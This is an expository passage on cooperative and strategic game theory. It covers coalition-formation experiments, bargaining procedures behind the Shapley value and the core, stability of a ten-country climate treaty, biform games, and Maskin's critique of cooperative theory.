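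*Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) replicated an older finding that bargainers with the most resources often end up outside the winning coalition. The experiments ran in a psychology laboratory and on two online platforms. Strong players claimed a larger share, which made them less attractive partners, and weak players expected this and turned to each other from the start. The random-proposer model has a similar effect, since a proposer who can choose looks for partners who will accept the smallest shares. But in the experiments, strong players' larger claims came from a norm that payoffs should match resources, and none of the models includes that norm.

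In *Humans and the core partition*, Collins and Etemadidavan (2022) had people play two glove games in an interactive simulation. Core coalitions formed in about 42% of 62 games. This is weak support for the core as a description of what people do, though the simulation tested whether people could find the right partner as well as whether they would accept a bad division.

### Is the strategic form more basic?

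In his history of the subject, Myerson argues that Nash made equilibrium analysis the general method when he proposed in 1951 to treat negotiations as moves in a larger game. Coalitions act only through their members, so a complete account of an agreement has to explain why each member chose to sign it. In 1974 Harsanyi added the practical reason that rebuilding a solution as the equilibrium of a bargaining game shows what the solution assumes about how people bargain. Abhinay Muthoo went further and argued that a coalition-form solution matters mainly if such a game exists.

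The glove game supports Harsanyi's point and undermines Muthoo's. Rogna collects variants of Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure that differ only in who may have to leave after a proposal is refused. Every row below uses the same coalition form and assumes patient players.

| After a refusal | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | Matching solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer may have to leave | 2/3 | 1/6 each | Shapley value |
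| Anyone at the table may have to leave | 4/9 | 5/18 each | Solidarity value |
| One of the responders may have to leave | 1/3 | 1/3 each | Equal split |
| The person who refused proposes next | 1/2 | 1/2 for one, 0 for the other | None of these |
| Anyone can propose at any moment | 1 | 0 each | Core |

A modeller who knows the bargaining rules can use them to predict the division, but picking a row of the table without knowing the rules amounts to assuming the division. Few negotiations have written rules about who drops out after a refusal, and the three firms about to form a cartel would have none.

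It is also too easy to design a procedure that produces a given coalition-form solution. Each player names a division, and if they all name the same one and the solution recommends it, it is carried out. Otherwise, they all get a bad outcome. Serrano points out that this works for any solution, so we learn nothing from it about a particular one. He is reluctant to call bargaining games the "foundations" of a solution, because a foundation should be robust and a game tree often is not. He thinks the term fits the axioms better.

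Osborne and Rubinstein hold that neither kind of model is more basic, since a group's possible actions are as legitimate a starting point as an individual's. Aumann, who did much to build both theories, said in his Nobel lecture that coalitional theory had produced "the central insights of game theory".

The strategic form seems more basic as a description of negotiation, where each player chooses whether to sign, but a strategic model is not necessarily a better guide when nobody knows the moves. Most of the bargaining games also don't explain why players keep to an accepted offer, because they still rely on Nash's umpire to enforce it. A modeller who replaces the umpire with repeated play, as Aumann did, again finds a wide range of possible divisions.

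The evidence for a solution is stronger when several unrelated procedures lead to it than when only one does. Simultaneous demands and alternating offers both lead to Nash's bargaining solution. The Shapley value results from Hart and Mas-Colell's draws, from Winter's demands in some games, and from a 1989 model by Faruk Gul in which players meet in random pairs and buy one another's resources. In a later survey, Serrano lists procedures for nearly all the main coalition-form solutions and finds it remarkable that the stable set, the oldest of them, still has none.

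## Choosing between the two models

Whichever model is more basic, the choice between them for a particular problem usually depends on whether agreements can be enforced, the rules of play, effects on outsiders, private information, and the question the modeller wants to answer.

### Five tests

The first question is whether an agreement can be enforced, because a coalition's value assumes that its members will carry out their joint plan. The coalition form suits the three towns that share a water plant, because they can sign a construction contract and a court would make each town pay its share. Countries that sign a climate treaty have no such court, which Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, calls the essential feature of environmental treaties. To predict whether a treaty will last, a modeller has to work out what each country would gain by breaking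 it, and this requires the strategies and payoffs of the strategic form.

To use the strategic form, the modeller also needs to know the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. A sealed-bid auction has published rules on both, so the strategic form suits it. When a parts supplier haggles with several manufacturers, no written rules set who speaks first or what follows a refusal. Brandenburger and Stuart prefer the coalition form for such dealings because it gives nobody the power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A player's strength then depends only on what each group of players could earn. They accept that some sellers do post prices, and the strategic form suits a shop that does this.

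A coalition form gives each group only one number, so it matters whether outsiders can affect what the group gets. East and West can build a plant for 40 million dollars whatever South does, so one number is enough. But if two countries agree to catch fewer fish in a shared sea, their gain depends on how many more fish a third country then catches, so the modeller needs a strategic form or a partition function.

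Private information can make a coalition value misleading even when only two people are involved. Suppose a used car is worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to its seller if it is good, and 4 and 2 if it is bad. Trading creates a gain of 2 either way, so from the coalition form we would expect them always to trade. But if only the seller knows the car's condition, and the buyer thinks both conditions equally likely, the buyer will pay at most the average value of 7, and a seller with a good car will refuse. The buyer can work out that only bad cars are for sale and so will pay at most 4, which leaves good cars unsold. The three towns do not have this problem if their engineers have published the costs.

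The last test is whether the question is about how players will behave, how they will divide a gain, or who will join a coalition. A competition authority forecasting prices after a merger needs the strategic form, while the merging companies need the coalition form to divide the savings. Questions about who will join usually need elements of both models, because a player's decision to join depends on the share it would receive.

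The tests can favour different models. For example, theorists have used both models to study climate treaties and reached opposite conclusions. Enforcement and effects on outsiders should usually count most, because a mistake about either makes the coalition values wrong.

### Ten countries and a climate treaty

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut their emissions. Each country gains Q, the total cut by all ten, and loses q²/2 from its own cut of q, so its payoff is Q − q²/2.

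A country acting alone counts only its own gain. One more unit brings it 1 and costs it q, the amount it already cuts, so it cuts 1 unit whatever the others do. The total cut is then 10, and each country gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten act together, they count the gain to all of them, which is 10 per unit, so each cuts 10 units. The total cut is then 100, and each country gets 100 − 50 = 50.

Now suppose s countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint payoff, while the others act alone. Each member cuts by s and each outsider by 1, so the total is s² + 10 − s. The payoffs are

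member: 10 − s + s²/2, outsider: 9.5 − s + s².

| Members | Total cut | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

In the strategic version, each country decides whether to sign. A treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving while the others stay, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A member of a treaty of s countries who leaves becomes an outsider to a treaty of s − 1. Staying is at least as good if

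10 − s + s²/2 ≥ 9.5 − (s − 1) + (s − 1)²,

which simplifies to (s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0. So no treaty of more than three countries lasts. A member of a treaty of four, for example, gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving. A treaty of three only just lasts, because a member gets 11.5 either way. An outsider would not join it, since its payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14. With three members, the ten countries earn 143 between them, out of a possible 500.

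In the coalition version, the modeller first needs a value for every group. Under the gamma assumption, outsiders act alone, so a group of s countries is worth s times the member's payoff in the formula above. The average payoff per member rises with the size of the group and reaches 41.5 for nine countries. If all ten sign and get 50 each, no smaller group can offer its members as much, so the treaty of ten is in the core.

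### What a leaver expects

Both versions use the same payoffs, and a given treaty leads to the same cuts in each. They differ only in what a country leaving the ten-country treaty expects the other nine to do.

| What the leaver expects | Leaver's payoff | Does the treaty of ten hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine stay together | 81.5 | No |
| One more country leaves, and eight stay | 65.5 | No |
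| Countries keep leaving until three are left | 15.5 | Yes |
| The treaty collapses | 9.5 | Yes |

Suppose a country thinks that if it leaves, the other nine will stay together with probability p and the treaty will otherwise collapse. Its expected payoff from leaving is 9.5 + 72p, so it stays only if p is at most 9/16.

Neither extreme expectation is convincing here. The internal stability test assumes that the nine remaining countries stay together, although a treaty of nine fails the same test. The gamma assumption is that they give up the treaty, which would punish the leaver but reduce each of their own payoffs from 41.5 to 9.5. In the three-firm market, by contrast, a leaver had good reason to expect the other two firms to separate, because they gained by doing so.

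The second row comes from assuming that each country foresees later departures. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to a 2006 article by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis. If countries leave one at a time, and stay when they would gain nothing by leaving, treaties of three, five and eight countries hold. A member of the treaty of eight gets 34 but would end up with 29.5 if it left, because two more countries would follow. The treaty of ten still fails, but the treaty of eight preserves far more cooperation than the treaty of three.

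### The dispute over climate treaties

The internal and external tests come from a 1983 study of cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) applied them to environmental treaties and found that, without further incentives, typically only two or three countries would sign. Barrett also modelled a treaty as a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate, and again found that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

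In Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, so three is not a general limit. Three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 are few enough for others.

Chander and Tulkens introduced the gamma assumption to the subject in the 1990s and showed that the core contains a treaty of all countries. Their proof constructs the treaty, including the payments between countries. Under the rule they give in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (2006), each country is repaid the output it gives up and pays a share of the world's lost output in proportion to the harm that extra emissions do to it. Equal countries would pay one another nothing, but unequal countries need the payments because a poor country that suffers little from pollution has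 no other reason to sign.

They also object that the small-treaty studies mostly assume identical countries and report only the number of signatories, which leaves out who pays whom and how much pollution remains. They ask why separate treaties would not merge if all the members could gain. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) defends the gamma prediction by assuming that groups can freely merge or split and care only about their final payoffs. This is more natural than assuming that a broken treaty can never re-form, but countries that can re-form a treaty can also do so without the country that left.

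Real treaties provide a little evidence against the expectation that a treaty collapses when a member leaves. Grabisch and colleagues mention that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol after signing it and that the United States left the Paris Agreement. Neither departure ended the treaty. But neither treaty required cuts close to the joint optimum, so the remaining members had less to lose by staying.

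Grabisch and colleagues combine the two approaches. Countries join or leave one at a time, and a country is more likely to move if it has more to gain. The resulting group divides its gamma value according to what each country added when it joined or left. If there is no penalty for leaving, at most two countries end up in the treaty. In their four-country example, three countries suffer from pollution and the fourth does not. The fourth gets 3.076 in a treaty of all four and 4.5 if it leaves. A penalty of 1.424 for leaving, perhaps damage to its reputation, removes its incentive to leave, and the full treaty then lasts.

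The full treaty may still not form. In the same example, countries that look only one step ahead reach it only if the fourth country moves first, which happens with probability 19%. Otherwise they stop at a two-country coalition. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would move toward the full treaty, since every country does at least as well under it.

A leaving cost can partly replace a court in enforcing an agreement, but it may need to be very large. The ten equal countries would need a cost of 81.5 − 50 = 31.5, more than three times what each country earns without a treaty.

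### Biform games

Brandenburger and Stuart's biform game, published in 2007, uses the strategic form for what players do and the coalition form for how they divide the results. It has two stages:

1. Each player chooses a strategy.
2. Each combination of strategies leads to its own coalition form, and the players bargain over the total.

To choose a strategy, a player needs to predict a payoff from the bargaining. Brandenburger and Stuart take the smallest and largest shares the player could get in the core. Each player has a confidence index α between 0 and 1, and counts the second stage as worth

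α × (largest share) + (1 − α) × (smallest share).

This turns the whole problem into an ordinary strategic form, and the modeller can look for its Nash equilibria.

"Biform Games" gives an example in which a supplier can make one part, at a cost of 1, and sell it to one of two manufacturers. Customers will pay 9 for a product from firm 1 and 3 for one from firm 2. There are many customers, so either firm can charge the full amount. Firm 2 would pay up to 3 for the part, so firm 1 has to pay at least 3, and it will pay at most 9. After its cost of 1, the supplier earns between 2 and 8.

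The supplier can also spend 1 on advertising its part, which raises what customers will pay for firm 2's product to 7. Firm 1 then has to pay at least 7, and the supplier earns between 5 and 7 after the cost of the advertising. Advertising is worthwhile if 5 + 2α > 2 + 6α, or α < 3/4, so only a supplier very confident of its bargaining skill would not advertise.

The advertising doesn't improve what customers end up buying, because firm 1 still gets the part. It reduces the total gain from 8 to 7 but strengthens the supplier's bargaining position. A purely coalitional model would take the coalitions' values as given and omit the decision to advertise, while a purely strategic model would have to specify how the supplier and firm 1 bargain.

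Brandenburger and Stuart also give three conditions under which every equilibrium reaches the largest total. First, at the second stage, the amounts that the players add to the grand coalition must sum to its value. Second, no player's strategy may affect what the others could earn without that player. Third, whether a change in a player's strategy raises or lowers the total must not depend on what the others do. The advertising example violates the first condition, because the supplier adds 8 and firm 1 adds 6, while the grand coalition's value is only 8.

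The confidence indices are subjective, so if the supplier and firm 1 are both confident, they may together expect more than there is to divide. This is realistic, but it makes the prediction depend on numbers that are hard to observe. *Generalized Biform Games* replaces the index with a broader kind of average over the amounts a player might get, partly because the original model often lacks a unique solution.

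Xiang and colleagues (2025) show how to turn any strategic-form game into a biform game. For each combination of strategies, a coalition's value is the sum of its members' payoffs under it. The players then divide the total according to a rule they have agreed on, and that rule determines how they behave.

Two herders share a pasture. Each gets 10 if both limit their flocks and 5 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 12 and the other gets nothing. The Shapley value gives each herder what they earned, so both still overgraze. If they split the total equally, a herder who limits the flock instead of overgrazing gets 10 rather than 6 when the other limits theirs, and 6 rather than 5 when the other overgrazes. Both therefore limit their flocks.

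Xiang and colleagues prove that under equal division, the combination with the largest total payoff is always an equilibrium of the new game. They also state that it is an equilibrium of the original game, but their own herder example is a counterexample. Likewise, if the ten countries in the climate example had to pool their payoffs and share them equally, each would choose to cut by 10. But the rule has to bind the herders or countries before they act, which requires the enforcement that a climate treaty lacks.

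### Signs of a wrong choice

A modeller sometimes finds out only after solving the model that it was the wrong one.

| Sign | Form in doubt | Example | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's value depends on how outsiders behave | Coalition | One country is worth 9.5 or 81.5 | A partition function, or a strategic model of who joins |
| The core is empty | Coalition | Three people dividing a dollar by majority vote | Look for a missing decision, or model the bargaining |
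| A huge set of equilibria | Strategic | A seller and a buyer who meet every day | Treat the choice among equilibria as bargaining |
| The answer flips with the order of moves | Strategic | Two firms choosing outputs | Find out the real order, or drop it |

An empty core can reflect real instability or something the model leaves out. Brandenburger and Stuart describe two firms that can each make two units, and three buyers each willing to pay 4 for one unit. Each firm has a small fixed cost if it operates. Modeled as a coalition-form game, this situation has an empty core. If paying the fixed cost is instead a first-stage decision, every second-stage game has a nonempty core. A firm that pays alone earns 8 minus the cost, and if both pay, competition leaves both with a loss. Some instability remains, but the model now shows that it comes from each firm wanting to be the only one to pay.

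When players meet repeatedly, as Kalai's seller and buyer do, the game often has a huge set of equilibria. The modeller can use Nash's bargaining solution to choose among them.

The order of moves can change how much each firm earns. If the market with price 12 − Q has only two firms, each earns 16 when they choose at the same time, but a firm that commits first earns 18 and leaves the other 9. A modeller who does not know which firm moves first cannot tell which will earn the 18. If the firms can sign an agreement, the modeller can use the coalition form, which leaves out the order of moves. When each firm is worth 16 alone and the pair is worth 36, each firm gets between 16 and 20 in the core.

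Equilibria can also depend heavily on the list of strategies. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, points out that adding one strategy can remove an equilibrium, even if its payoffs are close to those of an existing strategy. In Aumann's game, for example, both players get 9 if both play risky. If each could also choose a strategy that paid 9.1 against a risky player and left that player with nothing, both playing risky would no longer be an equilibrium. The pair could still earn at most 18 together. For this reason, Maskin considers the coalition form more robust. If a modeller is unsure which strategies to include, it is worth adding a plausible one to see whether the prediction changes.

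### Maskin's criticism

Despite this advantage, economists use the coalition form much less than the strategic form. Maskin, an economist, notes that one leading graduate textbook contains no cooperative theory at all, and says that the Nobel prizes for game theory had all rewarded noncooperative work. This is a strict reading, since Shapley shared the 2012 prize for work on stable matching, which is closely related to the core. Maskin had already given a lecture in Toulouse on the subject in 2004, under the title *What's Wrong with Cooperative Game Theory (and the Coase Theorem)?*

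Maskin's explanation is that the coalition form rules out one coalition's effects on another, although much of economics is about such effects, as when unions bargain with employers, companies compete, or countries trade. He says that even the theories that allow for these effects usually assume that everyone joins the grand coalition.

A three-player example shows why they might not. Players 1 and 2 can produce 12 together, players 1 and 3 can produce 13, players 2 and 3 14, and all three 24. A player alone produces nothing, but gets 9 if the other two form a pair, because the pair's output also benefits outsiders. Suppose the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, and player 1 makes the offers.

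1. If player 2 refuses to join, players 1 and 2 compete to sign player 3. Player 1 can earn 13 with player 3 but gets 9 by losing, and so bids at most 4. Player 2 can bid up to 14 − 9 = 5, so player 2 wins with a bid of 4 and keeps 10.
2. Player 1 therefore has to offer player 2 at least 10 to join.
3. If players 1 and 2 are together, player 3 can get 9 by staying out, so player 3 also needs 9.
4. Player 1 would keep 24 − 19 = 5 from a coalition of all three. By letting the other two pair up, player 1 gets 9.

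Players 2 and 3 therefore form a pair, and player 1 stays out. The three players earn a total of 23 instead of 24. Maskin reaches a similar result for every other order of arrival.

The example shows that the grand coalition can fail to form even when it earns the most. But this result requires bargaining to end once the pair has formed, a rule Maskin does not discuss. If bargaining continued, the pair and player 1 could merge and share the extra 1. Chander and Tulkens (2006) raise a similar objection to an earlier paper of Maskin's, which assumed that players can cut off communication with each other. They ask whether that assumption already contains the conclusion, and report that Maskin agreed that without it everyone would join.

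Maskin also says that developing an approach that allows several coalitions to form is an open problem. This description fits the core and the Shapley value better than it fits the whole field. Hart and Kurz's stability tests and Ray and Vohra's binding agreements both allow several coalitions to form and last, although they add strategic reasoning to the coalition form to do so.

### Private information and changing conditions

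A coalition form usually gives each group a single value that everyone knows. The used-car example shows what can go wrong when only one member knows the value. Theorists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information: Some Open Problems* describes questions they had not solved.

Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 article extends their threat-based value to strategic-form games in which players have private information. For two players, this value equals Kalai and Kalai's coco value. One of its axioms is that the players reach the largest possible total payoff. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this reasonable for evaluating a cooperative outcome, but point out that Ray and Vohra, and Maskin in one of his models, reject it. A buyer and seller who cannot trust each other's word about a car may also fail to reach that total.

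Other work deals with values that nobody knows yet. In *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) let players sign a contract before they learn which of several possible situations they are in. The contract states what each player will get in every situation. For example, suppose two partners can earn 8 each alone in any year. Together they earn 30 in a good year and 10 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. In a bad year, no division of the 10 would keep them together. But if they sign a contract beforehand to split everything equally, each expects to earn 10 on average, which is more than the 8 they would earn alone.

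When the players agree on the probabilities, a contract that shares out the full amount in every situation is in the core exactly when each group's average payment is at least its average value. Grabisch and Lorenzini found no such simple test for players with different beliefs. Their model leaves out private information by assuming that no player learns anything before the others do. It also assumes that contracts are enforced, since in a bad year each partner would rather leave and earn 8 than stay and get 5.

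Conditions can also change gradually, as when pollution builds up in the atmosphere, so a division that every country would accept today may be unacceptable to some in twenty years. In 2003, Leon Petrosjan and Georges Zaccour proposed spreading the Shapley value's payments over time so that every country would want to stay in the treaty at each later date. Their treaty depends on the same assumption as the gamma core, that if any country left, all the others would stop cooperating.
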